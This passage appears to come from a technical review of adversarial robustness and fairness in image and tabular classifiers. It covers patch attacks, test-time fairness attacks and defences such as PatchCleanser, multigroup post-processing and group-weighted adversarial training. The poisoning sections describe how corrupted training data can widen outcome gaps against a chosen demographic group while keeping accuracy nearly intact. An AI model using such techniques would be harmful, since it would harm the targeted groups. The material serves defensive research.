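To see how much the measures differ in practice, Lin, Lucas and colleagues trained networks on a German dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign. They combined six network designs with adversarial training against two kinds of small pixel change, and trained each combination from 100 random starting points, for a total of 1,200 networks. Among networks that differed only in their starting point, group-based robustness usually varied more than the other measures did. Its correlation with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted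 robustness was weak, between −0.4 and 0.4. This held for every combination according to the paper's text, but only for "most" according to a figure caption.

The result means that an engineer who trains the same network several times and keeps the one with the best standard score may not get the one that best resists this attack. It is weaker evidence about choosing between very different models, because networks that differ only in their starting point tend to have similar standard scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. An undefended network would probably do badly on all the robustness measures.

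Group-based robustness also depends on the choice of classes. Using a dataset of 60 public figures, the researchers randomly chose 75 pairs of groups, each with one group of attackers and one group of people to impersonate. A single face-recognition network's group-based robustness varied widely across these pairs. Each standard measure gave the network one value, which was sometimes outside that range.

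A thorough test takes a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for every wrong answer that would help the attacker, up to seven for one speed-limit sign. The researchers developed a method that finds almost as many successful attacks with about as much computation as a single attack. It succeeded up to 15 times as often as attacking towards one class picked at random. They also adapted adversarial training to the attacker's goal, which raised group-based robustness by a factor of up to 3.52 in a face-recognition scenario, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

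All the traffic-sign attacks changed digital images and assumed full access to the network. They do not show how often a car would brake. A driving system also has a tracker, which made a large difference in the stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues.

### Attacks on fairness at test time

An attacker may also want to widen the gap between groups of people. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, report that a seemingly fair model can show large differences between groups after imperceptible changes to its inputs. Existing methods for making models fair do not guarantee fairness under such changes. A fairness audit on unaltered data therefore does not test for this risk.

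Some systems try to be fair by estimating which group each person belongs to, and an attacker can distort those estimates. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes an attack on an image search engine that reorders its results to represent demographic groups fairly. The attacker makes changes to images that people cannot see but that cause a neural network to assign a person to the wrong group, so the engine reorders its results using the wrong groups. The attacker doesn't need to know how the search engine ranks its results or which other images it holds.

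### Corrupting the training data to harm one group

In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) credit *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2021) with showing experimentally that poisoning can directly target a chosen subpopulation while limiting the effect on everyone else. The attackers in the 2021 paper may change any part of the training data, whether or not it belongs to the group they want to harm.

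The most detailed results on images of people come from Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*. They attacked networks that predict whether a face is smiling, attractive or young. They chose attractiveness, a subjective label, partly as a hard case to compare with smiling. They poisoned 5% of the training data with altered faces that look normal and keep their correct labels. Anyone checking the training set would still find it balanced between men and women. The attacker knows the network and how it is trained, but cannot access the test images.

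The table shows how one of the paper's two versions of the attack affects the LightCNN-9 network. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the network gives the positive answer for men and for women. Accuracy is balanced, meaning that positive and negative cases get equal weight.

| Task and dataset | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
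| Attractiveness, CelebA | 0.9 | 50.8 | 77.3% | 68.0% |
| Smiling, CelebA | 1.8 | 15.5 | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Age, CelebA | 2.9 | 35.7 | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| Age, FairFace | 6.5 | 33.2 | 74.2% | 72.3% |

On FairFace, the gap grew by 27 points while accuracy fell by only 2, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the attack. For attractiveness, accuracy fell by 9 points, which an attentive operator should notice. Smiling was the hardest to corrupt. Four earlier poisoning methods were much weaker, and the best of them produced a gap of 6.3 points for attractiveness on the same network.

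Some of the published figures contain errors. One score is 0.3272 in the text but 1.0160 in the table, and two results for the other version of the attack repeat earlier entries on all three measures. These errors are unlikely to change the conclusion, because the attack widened the gap for every task and all three networks. A more important limit is that the researchers retrained only the last part of each network on the poisoned data, so the effect on a network trained from scratch may differ.

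Zeng and colleagues also tested a defence that alters the training images so that the current network treats the groups as unequally as possible, then trains the network on these images with equal weight for each group. With twice as much poison as before, the defence reduced the gap on LightCNN-9 from 45 to 18 points for attractiveness and from 13 to 6 for smiling. For age, the gap fell from 31 to 13 on CelebA and from 33 to 14 on FairFace. All four gaps were still larger than before the attack. Accuracy improved in three of the four cases, but on FairFace it dropped from 72.5% to 66.5%.

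In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) studied how much unfairness poisoning can cause when the data are tables of personal characteristics instead of images. The attacker wants to increase the difference in outcomes between two groups while keeping overall performance acceptable. The paper uses two measures of unfairness. Statistical parity difference is the gap in how often each group gets the favourable prediction, which is also the gap in the table above. Equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and reach 1 if the model uses only group membership to make predictions.

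Chan and Tong prove that poisoning can force this outcome on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. They assume the attacker can add as many training examples as necessary, so the proof does not show that a small number is enough. In experiments with four kinds of model, their attack reached the maximum unfairness for several models on several datasets. It usually increased unfairness more than earlier attacks did, with a similar or slightly larger loss of accuracy.

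Maximum unfairness is hard to hide, however. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the correct answer is "yes" for 60% of one and 40% of the other. A model that says "yes" to everyone in the first group and "no" to everyone in the second is right only 60% of the time. An attacker who needs to keep accuracy high would have to accept a smaller gap between the groups, unless group membership already predicts the outcome well.

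### A few labels can reverse every prediction

Corrupted data often come from one part of a dataset. For example, some groups may answer a survey less accurately, or some websites may be unreliable. Hu and colleagues ask whether a learning algorithm can keep such corruption from affecting everyone else.

They show with a simple example that ERM can fail to do this. ERM chooses between two models, one that predicts 0 for everyone and one that predicts 1 for everyone. Half of the population has the label 0 and half has the label 1. ERM picks the model that predicts the more common label in the training data, and in a random sample the two labels will be nearly tied.

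Suppose the sample has 501 people from region A, all labelled 0, and 499 from region B, all labelled 1. ERM predicts 0 for everyone. If an attacker changes two of region A's labels to 1, ERM predicts 1 for everyone. The overall error against the true labels rises only from 49.9% to 50.1%, but the error in region A rises from 0% to 100%, even in towns whose data the attacker didn't change.

A random sample of 1,000 people will usually be less evenly split than this, and the attacker would need to change about 13 labels on average. For a million people the average is about 400, or 0.04% of the data, so the share of labels the attacker must change falls as the dataset grows.

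### Multigroup robustness

Hu and colleagues call an algorithm multigroup robust if the amount of corruption in a group's data roughly limits how far corruption can change the algorithm's average prediction for that group. Multi-robustness instead means low robust error on every named group at once when inputs are attacked at test time.

Let p be the predictor trained on the clean data and p′ the one trained on the corrupted data. Each gives a number between 0 and 1 for every person. With n people in the clean data, the following must hold for every named group C:

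| E[ (p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x is in C) ] | ≤ (L + D)/n + ε.

L is the net change in the number of positive labels in the group, and D is the number of people the attacker added to or removed from it. The small number ε allows for chance. If nobody has changed the group's data, L and D are zero, and the left side can be at most ε. The inequality has to hold for all groups at once with high probability, however the attacker corrupts the data.

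In the example, region A's side of the inequality may be at most ε + 0.002 after two labels change. Under ERM it reaches 0.5, because the prediction changes from 0 to 1 for everyone in region A, half of the population.

The definition has three gaps. If the attacker corrupts the group's own data, the right side grows and the group loses protection. The left side also includes the group's share of the population, so the average prediction for a group that makes up 2% of the population could move by 0.5 even if ε is only 0.01. Finally, the definition limits the change in a group's average prediction, not its error rate. If half of a group has the label 1, a model could swap every person's correct prediction for the wrong one without changing the average.

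### Multiaccuracy and the post-processing step

For a few groups that don't overlap, an engineer could train a separate model on each group's data. This becomes impractical with many overlapping groups, and each model would lose whatever it could have learned from the others' data. Hu and colleagues use multiaccuracy instead, an existing idea from research on fairness. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is close to the average label in every named group:

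| E[ (y − p(x)) · 1(x is in C) ] | ≤ ε for every group C.

Multiaccuracy limits the damage from corrupted data because it requires an algorithm's average prediction for each group to match that group's average label in the training data. If an attacker corrupts other people's data but leaves group C's alone, the average label in C stays the same, so the average prediction for C stays close to what it was before the attack. For this to hold beyond the training data, the algorithm must choose from a limited enough family of predictors that averages in the sample reflect averages in the population. Hu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a multigroup robust algorithm that gets the overall average right must be approximately multiaccurate.

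Their method adds a post-processing step to any existing model:

1. Train the model as usual on the data, which may be corrupted.
2. For each group, take the difference between its average prediction and its average label in the same data, and multiply it by the group's share of the data.
3. If the result is larger than ε for some group, move every prediction in that group by ε in the direction that reduces the difference, without going below 0 or above 1.
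4. Repeat until no group's result is larger than ε.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error on the training data by at least ε², so the process ends after at most 1/ε² corrections. With enough clean data, the corrected model's squared error on new data is at most 2ε higher than the original model's.

In the example with two regions and ε = 0.05, the step starts from a prediction of 0 for everyone on the clean data, then raises region B to 0.9 and leaves region A at 0. On the corrupted data, it starts from 1 for everyone, then lowers region A to 0.1 and leaves region B at 1. The two changed labels now move each prediction by 0.1 instead of 1. A cut-off of 0.5 then gives the correct answer for everyone in both cases.

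The step needs no clean data, but someone has to specify the groups beforehand. If the engineer no longer has the original training data and uses a new dataset for the corrections, the guarantee covers only tampering with the new dataset.

The formal guarantee is weak for datasets of ordinary size. For six groups and ε = 0.1, it requires more than 12,500 examples, and even more if the original model comes from a large family of models. If the corrupted dataset is about as large as the clean one, the allowance for chance is 4ε, or 0.4, so the guarantee provides no protection for a group that makes up less than 40% of the population. Halving ε raises the minimum to about 200,000 examples.

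### Tests on census data

Hu and colleagues therefore also tested the method on the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey data for Louisiana. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 (20,667 people), had a job (43,589) or had public health insurance (16,879). Each group was a combination of race and sex.

In one set of tests, the researchers changed some white men's labels from 0 to 1, which made more of them appear to earn over $50,000 in the income data. They did not change the data for white women, Black women or Black men. In the income data, as the share of changed labels grew, logistic regression, a simple neural network and a nearest-neighbour model became less accurate on average for these other groups. With post-processing, the average predictions stayed close to the true averages, and accuracy was similar to that of the original models. In the health insurance data,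 only logistic regression became noticeably less accurate without post-processing.

In a more precise attack, the researchers added false data about white men to harm white women or Black men. Even small amounts of this data biased the unprotected models against the target group, and post-processing again prevented most of the effect.

Decision trees and XGBoost, which combines many trees, were already robust. The data listed each person's race and sex, so a tree could separate the groups and keep errors in one from affecting another. Post-processing did not change the decision trees at all. These models may need no special defence against corruption in unrelated groups if the group labels are available.

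The tests provide little information about small groups because the researchers multiplied the error in each group's average prediction by the group's share of the data. A group that makes up 2% of the data can never score above 0.02. For this reason, the researchers left Asian residents, who made up about 2% of each dataset, out of the main comparisons.

These datasets are tables of survey answers with yes-or-no labels, not images. The method does not yet cover classification with more than two classes, and a pedestrian detector also has to place boxes around people. The corrections also depend on knowing each person's groups at prediction time. A census table has a column for sex, but a car would have to estimate from the image whether a pedestrian is a child, and an attacker could try to mislead that estimate, as in the attack on image search.

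## A boosting algorithm that minimises the worst group's robust error

Ahmadi and colleagues propose a training method that defends against attacks at test time and needs group labels only during training. A car using it would not need to identify a pedestrian as a child to protect her. The goal is multi-robustness, which means low robust error on every named group at once. The method is a form of boosting, which trains many classifiers in turn, gives more weight to the data on which earlier ones failed, and combines the results.

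*Certifiable (Multi)Robustness Against Patch Attacks Using ERM* (2023) was the first version of the paper, and patches remain its main application. Boosting has to keep a weight for every altered version of every training image, which is impossible if the attacker can print any pattern. PatchCleanser reduces the number of versions to a few hundred.

### How two masks replace countless patches

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker's patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of the area. The patch can go in 37,249 positions and carry any design. Wherever it is, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, placed in an overlapping six-by-six grid, are enough to guarantee that at least one hides the whole patch, but the defender does not know which one.

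PatchCleanser finds out by masking the image twice:

1. It covers the image with each mask in turn and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every one of the 36 masks on top. If all 36 labels then match the one from the first mask, it outputs that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

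*PatchCleanser* gives the right answer against every possible patch if the classifier would label the unaltered image correctly under every pair of the masks, a condition the paper calls two-mask correctness. One of the first masks hides the patch, so the masked image is the same as it would be without an attack, and the classifier labels it correctly whichever second mask is added. A first mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The method discards that first mask because the labels disagree.

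There are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases in which both masks are in the same place, which gives 666 masked images. A classifier that labels all of them correctly is therefore safe against all the patches. Ahmadi and colleagues use the masked images as the perturbation set U(x) and write k for their number. The robust error against patches can't be higher than the robust error on the masked images.

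On ImageNet, the most accurate version of PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of unaltered images, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. For 62.1% of images, no patch covering 2% of the image could cause an error. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats these figures.

The protection has limits that matter on a road. In one test it took 0.67 seconds per image, during which a camera at 30 frames a second records 20 frames. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of images. For video, *PatchCleanser* suggests running the defence on some of the frames. The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size, and the guarantee fails if the real patch is larger. Two patches are harder to handle than one of the same total size. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2%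 against a single patch of 2%. PatchCleanser also assigns one label to a whole image, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find each person.

### Why ERM can choose the wrong classifier

PatchCleanser prepares a classifier for the masks by adding randomly placed pairs of masks to the training images and running ERM on the enlarged dataset. This works if some classifier in the family labels every masked training image correctly, because ERM will then find one with no errors. Such a classifier probably does not exist for real photographs, since even the best version of PatchCleanser left 38% of the ImageNet images without a certificate.

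Ahmadi and colleagues construct an example of what can happen otherwise. Their example uses points on a line, which are easier to picture as scores that a system gives to images. The system answers "pedestrian" if the score is above a threshold. With their parameter n set to 10, there are 20 images, each with ten altered versions. Unaltered images score 1 if they show a pedestrian and −1 if they show an empty street. The altered versions score as follows:

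| Images | Scores of the ten altered versions |
|---|---|
| 9 with a pedestrian | one at 0, nine at 0.75 |
| 1 with a pedestrian | all at 0.75 |
| 9 of empty streets | all at −0.75 |
| 1 of an empty street | all at 0 |

Errors come only from the versions that score 0. Nine of these come from nine different pedestrian images, and ten come from a single image of an empty street. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies the nine pedestrian versions, and a threshold of −0.5 misclassifies the ten empty-street versions. ERM chooses 0.5 because that threshold makes 9 mistakes rather than 10.

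| Threshold | Wrong versions out of 200 | Images with a wrong version | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chosen by ERM) | 9 | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| −0.5 | 10 | 1 of 20 | 5% |

With the high threshold, an attacker can hide nine of the ten pedestrians, whereas with the low one he can cause a false alarm on one empty street. ERM counts each misclassified version of an image as a separate error, although the attacker needs only one per image.

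In this example, the robust error of ERM's choice is nine times the best achievable, and in larger versions it is k − 1 times. This is close to the worst case, because the ratio cannot exceed k. An image with an error has at least one wrong version out of k, so a classifier's robust error is at most k times its share of wrong versions. ERM's share of wrong versions is no higher than the best achievable robust error. With 666 masked images, ERM could in principle have a robust error of 67% where 0.1% is achievable. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does with photographs.

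### Adding groups to the example

Ahmadi and colleagues use the example only for the average, but it can be extended to groups. If images with a pedestrian form one group and empty streets another, the high threshold's worst group is the pedestrians, with a robust error of 90%, and the low threshold's is the empty streets, with 10%. The low threshold is therefore better for the worst group as well as on average.

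Now suppose the troublesome picture of an empty street is the only one taken at night, and night scenes form their own group. The classifier still receives only the score, not the time of day.

| Classifier | Average robust error | Pedestrians | Empty streets by day | Night scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 45% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Low threshold | 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random draw between them | 26% | 47% | 0% | 47% |

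The high threshold now has a slightly lower robust error on the worst group, 90% against 100%, although its average robust error is nine times as high. No fixed rule based on the score can get the worst group's error below 90%, because it must give the same answer to every image that scores 0.

Choosing the threshold at random can lower the worst group's error. If the system uses the high threshold 53% of the time and the low one 47% of the time, an attack succeeds on about 47% of both pedestrians and night scenes. However, the average robust error is then 26% instead of 5%, to protect a group of one image. This is an improvement if the goal is to minimise the worst group's error, but a safety engineer might not consider it worthwhile.

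### The inner layer reweights the altered inputs

The algorithm has two layers. The inner one corrects ERM's way of counting mistakes, and the outer one deals with groups. The inner layer comes from Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, who treat training as a game in which a learner chooses classifiers and an attacker chooses an altered version of each input. It works as follows:

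1. Give every image the same total weight, and divide it equally among the image's altered versions.
2. Run ERM on the weighted versions to get a classifier.
3. Multiply the weight of every version that this classifier gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number. Then rescale the weights so that each image has the same total as before.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep all the classifiers.

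The rescaling in step 3 prevents an image from gaining importance merely because many of its versions are misclassified. In the example, we set η to 0.5 and give each image a total weight of 1, so each version starts at 0.1. The high threshold has a weighted error of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the low one has 10 × 0.1 = 1. ERM therefore chooses the high threshold in the first round, as before.

The nine misclassified versions then gain weight. Each has 0.143 after rescaling, which raises the high threshold's weighted error to 1.29. ERM now chooses the low threshold, which misclassifies all ten versions of the night image. Those ten weights all rise by the same factor, so rescaling returns each to 0.1. The low threshold's weighted error therefore stays at 1, and ERM chooses it in every later round. From the third round onwards, a majority vote among the classifiers agrees with the low threshold and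 has an average robust error of 5%.

Feige and colleagues have the attacker commit to an altered input before the system draws one of the classifiers at random. They prove that the expected error is close to the lowest that any such mixture can achieve. PatchCleanser has the stronger requirement that a single classifier be right on all 666 masked versions of an image, so Ahmadi and colleagues use a majority vote of the classifiers instead. They also extend the proof from finite families of classifiers to infinite ones, provided that the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, is finite.

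For a single group, they prove that 32 · ln k / ε² rounds are enough. With a large enough training set, the vote's robust error on new images is then, with high probability, at most

2 · OPT + ε,

where OPT is the lowest robust error of any single classifier in the family and ε is a tolerance that the engineer chooses. For 666 masked images and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 20,800 rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the thesis of Omar Montasser, a co-author of the paper, restates the single-group result and explains its appeal. Other methods assume a procedure that directly minimises robust loss on the training data. This algorithm builds one out of ordinary ERM.

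### The outer layer reweights the groups

The inner layer reduces the average robust error, so it could still leave all the remaining errors in one group. The outer layer runs it again and again with different weights on the groups:

1. Give every group the same weight, and divide it equally among the group's training images.
2. Run the whole inner layer on the weighted images to get a majority-vote predictor.
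3. Measure each group's robust error under this predictor, and raise the weights of the groups with high errors.
4. Repeat from step 2, and keep all the predictors.

In the extended example, each of the three groups starts with a third of the weight, even though the night group contains one image and the pedestrian group contains ten. The weighted robust error is 0.30 for the high threshold and 0.33 for the low one, so the first predictor uses the high threshold. The attack then succeeds on 90% of the pedestrians, so the algorithm raises that group's weight, and the second predictor uses the low threshold. This raises the night group's weight. The algorithm keeps switching between the thresholds, and the mix of predictors approaches 53% high and 47% low, which equalises the two groups' robust errors.

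The groups in this example are disjoint. An appendix of *Certifiable (Multi)Robustness Against Patch Attacks Using ERM* also covers overlapping groups, which are usual in road scenes. A picture of a child at night can then receive weight from both the children group and the night-scene group.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The benchmark is the worst-group robust error of the best single classifier in the family H:

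OPT_max = min over h in H of max over groups G of E[ max over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) ≠ y), given that x is in G ].

In the example, OPT_max is 10% with two groups and 90% with three.

On the training data, Ahmadi and colleagues guarantee an expected robust error of at most OPT_max + ε in every group if the system picks one of the outer rounds' predictors at random. If it takes a majority vote among those predictors instead, the bound doubles.

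The factor of 2 arises because a vote can be wrong only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong, so its error rate can't exceed twice their average error rate. Suppose 100 classifiers vote on 100 images, and 51 of them get the same ten images wrong while the other 49 make no mistakes. The classifiers' average error is 5.1%, but the vote is wrong on 10% of the images.

The extended example shows how the doubling can affect a group. The random draw gives the pedestrians and the night scene a robust error of 47% each. A majority vote among the same predictors always follows the slightly more common one, the high threshold, which undoes the outer layer's sharing of errors and returns the error to 90% for the pedestrians and 0% for the night scene. When OPT_max is small, the doubling is tolerable, for instance when it raises the bound from 5% to about 10%. When OPT_max is 50% or more, the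 doubled bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing about the vote.

Each outer round uses a majority vote from the inner layer, and a lemma in the proof bounds this vote's error by the average error of its members. The lemma omits a factor of 2 that the proof for a single group includes at the same step. With the factor restored, the bounds would be roughly twice OPT_max for the random draw and four times OPT_max for the vote.

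This problem looks fixable. The outer layer could score each group by the average error of the inner classifiers, without taking the inner votes. A classifier drawn at random from all the rounds would then have a worst-group robust error of at most OPT_max plus a small tolerance, and a single vote among all the classifiers would have at most twice that error. The bound for the random draw would hold only if the attacker has to choose the alteration before the draw.

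For a driving system, the choice between drawing and voting also affects how long a failure lasts. If a sticker fools 53% of the classifiers, a vote fails on every frame for as long as the sticker looks the same to the camera. Drawing a new classifier for each frame scatters the failures. A tracker that deletes a track after five misses would then usually keep an existing track, but a tracker that needs six consecutive detections to create a track would take more than 5 seconds on average to do so.

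### Why the final model needs no group labels

The groups affect only the weights during training. The finished predictor labels an image without using its group membership. Ahmadi and colleagues give two reasons for wanting this. Some groups are defined by protected traits, such as race, that a decision system perhaps should not use. Other groups may be classes of object, such as stop signs, so giving the predictor the group would also give it the label.

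They say that earlier methods by Tosh and Hsu (2021) and Globus-Harris and colleagues (2022) are general enough to cover robust loss but use group membership at test time. This is itself a weakness under attack, because an attacker may be able to falsify the group, as with the image search engine.

Someone still has to label the groups in the training data. The theory also requires that groups depend on the features of the input and not on its correct label. "Images that show a pedestrian" therefore qualifies as a group only if those images can be identified from their unaltered features, as they can from the scores of 1 and −1 in the example.

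### One hard group sets the standard for all

The guarantee compares every group with the same number, OPT_max, which cannot be lower than the best achievable robust error of the hardest group. Suppose the lowest robust error any single classifier can reach is 40% for children at night, 15% for adults at night and 5% for adults by day. OPT_max is then at least 40%, so the algorithm could leave adults by day with a robust error of 40%, eight times the lowest achievable for them, and still meet its guarantee.

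This is a practical concern because of how the algorithm assigns weight. If children at night have the highest error round after round, the algorithm gives them nearly all of the weight, and the later classifiers are trained with little emphasis on reducing error for anyone else.

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a stricter standard, requiring each group's loss to be close to the lowest that any classifier in the family achieves on that group. This would hold the classifier to a loss of about 5% on adults by day and about 40% on children at night.

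| Group | Best achievable | Limit under OPT_max | Limit under Rothblum and Yona's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at night | 40% | at least 40% | 40% |
| Adults at night | 15% | at least 40% | 15% |
| Adults by day | 5% | at least 40% | 5% |

(All limits are before the tolerance ε, and those under OPT_max are for the random draw.)

A single classifier from the family often can't meet the stricter standard, because the best classifier for one group may do badly on another. If the groups are disjoint and each input's group is known, the system can use that group's best classifier. Overlapping groups are harder, since a child at night belongs to two groups whose best classifiers may disagree. Rothblum and Yona prove that a suitable predictor still exists for many measures of loss, including any that averages over the members of a group. The amount of data needed to learn it grows only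 with the logarithm of the number of groups.

But their work does not cover attacks, and their predictor may be more complex than any classifier in the family. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method handles robust loss without group labels at test time in exchange for a weaker limit on each group's error.

Adding a group is also risky because all groups share one benchmark. In the invented example, adding a night group with a single image raised OPT_max from 10% to 90%, which also raised the guaranteed limit for every other group. A group of images that nobody can classify, such as pedestrians almost completely hidden behind a van, would raise OPT_max to nearly 100%. Before adding a group, an engineer should check what robust error is achievable on that group alone.

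Rothblum and Yona warn that, under either standard, a guarantee relative to a family of classifiers is worth little if every classifier in the family is bad for some group, and that a developer who wanted to discriminate could choose such a family on purpose.

### Small groups and video windows

For new data, the tolerance in the guarantee grows from ε to ε / Pr(G), where Pr(G) is the group's share of the population. This is because the whole discrepancy, like the average robust error, may fall on one group.

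| Group | Share | Added error at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for an added error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the population | 50% | 2 points | 0.025 |
| A small group | 2% | 50 points | 0.001 |
| Children at night, at their share of the age labels used by Li and colleagues | 0.35% | 286 points | 0.00018 |
| One second of a ten-minute drive | 0.17% | 600 points | 0.00008 |

An added error of more than 100 points gives no guarantee. For the 2% group, the limit on error would be 50% even if OPT_max were zero, and higher for the vote.

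Better data collection could ease the problem for groups of people, because how reliably a group's error can be measured depends on the number of its images in the data, not on its share of the population. The theorem assumes a plain random sample, in which that number is roughly proportional to the group's population share. A dataset that deliberately includes many pictures of children at night should therefore do better than the formula suggests, although the guarantee would need a new proof.

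The theory fits short stretches of video much less well, although Ahmadi and colleagues give them as a reason for studying multi-robustness. The theorem assumes that the training images are drawn independently from the population. Neighbouring frames are not independent, and more data would not help.

The guarantee for new data covers new members of the groups in the training set. It does not apply when each group is one second of a recorded drive, because later drives add no frames to that second. The algorithm could still break up runs of failures in the recorded drives, and this might carry over to similar scenes, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theory is better suited to groups that recur from drive to drive, such as all frames in the critical range before a stop sign.

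### Fifty million calls to ERM

The stated number of rounds is 9 · ln g / ε² for the outer layer, where g is the number of groups, and 36 · ln k / ε² for each run of the inner layer. With g = 10 groups, k = 1,000 masked versions of each image and ε = 0.1, these are about 2,070 and 24,900 rounds. Each outer round runs the whole inner layer, and each inner round calls ERM once. Training therefore makes about 51 million ERM calls, which would take 98 years at one minute per call.

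The number of calls grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and the number of masks, so going from 10 groups to 100 doubles it. The tolerance ε has a much larger effect, since halving it multiplies the number of calls by 16. At ε = 0.01, which still adds 50 points for a 2% group, the algorithm needs about 500 billion calls.

The finished predictor is also large. Each vote in the two-layer algorithm would use all 51 million classifiers, and PatchCleanser would require a vote on each of at least 36 masked versions of every image.

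The bound on training data is no more practical. For a single group, it grows with (ln k)² / ε⁴ and with the VC dimension of the family. For 666 masks and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 2.7 million images per unit of VC dimension, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. A linear classifier with 100 features has a VC dimension of 101.

These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and a real problem may need far fewer rounds or images. In the example with two thresholds, the inner layer's vote settled on the better classifier after three rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept and report no experiments, so they do not measure how quickly it converges on photographs or how much it lowers the worst group's error.

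The theory also relies on exact ERM, which neural-network training only approximates, and the proof does not establish how much the guarantee weakens when the minimisation in each round is slightly inexact. The outer layer's rule of giving more weight to groups with a high robust error is the easiest part to apply to neural networks, because a training program can update the group weights during a single run.

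## Group-weighted adversarial training for neural networks

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm may need millions of complete training runs. Engineers instead train neural networks with methods that adjust the group weights during a single run. These methods lack the algorithm's guarantees, but researchers have tested them on real images.

### The objective and one training step

Let L_G(θ) be the average training loss of a network with parameters θ on attacked images from group G. The objective is

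min over θ of max over w of Σ w_G · L_G(θ),

where the weights w_G are at least zero and add up to 1. For a given network, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The objective is therefore the loss of the worst group, with a smooth training loss in place of the robust loss.

In practice, the program moves the weights gradually. One common training step works as follows:

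1. Take a batch of images and attack each one against the current network.
2. Calculate the average loss for each group in the batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · L_G), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Change θ slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, then start again with the next batch.

An invented example with η = 0.5 shows the third step.

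| Group | Old weight | Loss under attack | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children at night | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.48 |
| Adults at night | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| Adults by day | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.23 |

Children at night now account for almost half of the training loss, no matter how few are in the dataset. If their loss falls below that of the other groups, their weight shrinks again.

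The group weights come from group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst training loss over a set of named groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) developed an efficient way to train neural networks with group DRO. Their method doesn't involve attacks, so the adversarial versions add an attack as the first step and otherwise keep the same structure.

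### Small groups and overfitting

A large network can memorise its training data, which makes group DRO ineffective. As Sagawa and Hashimoto point out, if the average training loss falls almost to zero, so does the loss of every group. There are then no differences in loss for the group weights to reflect, even if the network does badly on new members of one group. Stronger regularisation, through a larger penalty on parameter size or early stopping, solved much of this problem. With it, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

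Adversarial training has a similar problem. After the learning rate drops, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images starts to rise. Some methods therefore set the weights using images held out of training. Xu and colleagues held out 300 images per class, but the datasets that Li and colleagues labelled contain about 71 children at night in total, too few to hold out 300.

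Small groups also make the second step noisy. If a group supplies 0.35% of the images, about 64% of random batches of 128 images contain none of its members. The program can draw the same number of images from every group, but the network then trains repeatedly on the same few children, which makes memorisation more likely.

### Changing the loss weight or the attack size

The first group-weighted method designed for adversarial training was Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021 alongside measurements of the accuracy gap between cats and cars. FRL separates a class's robust error into standard error and boundary error, which is the share of images the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them.

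FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and measures both errors for each class on the held-out images. If either error for a class exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, FRL can give that error more weight in the loss or train the class on stronger attacks. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Standard error, average | Standard error, worst class | Boundary error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
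|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| FRL, loss weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, stronger attacks | 16.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Loss weights greatly reduced the worst class's standard error but barely changed the worst boundary error. To find out why, the researchers gave the boundary error of one class, deer, up to 4.5 times as much weight. This lowered the boundary error for deer but raised the standard error. Training with stronger attacks on deer images lowered the boundary error without raising the standard error.

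Combining the two controls worked best but did not reach the target. On test images, the worst class's standard and boundary errors were still 9 to 10 points above average, almost twice the tolerance, and average accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.5 points. Protecting the worst class does not always reduce accuracy elsewhere, however. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same combination lowered the average standard error from 9.4% to 7.7%, the average robust error from 46.4% to 43.9% and the worst-class robust error from 73.7% to 64.0%.

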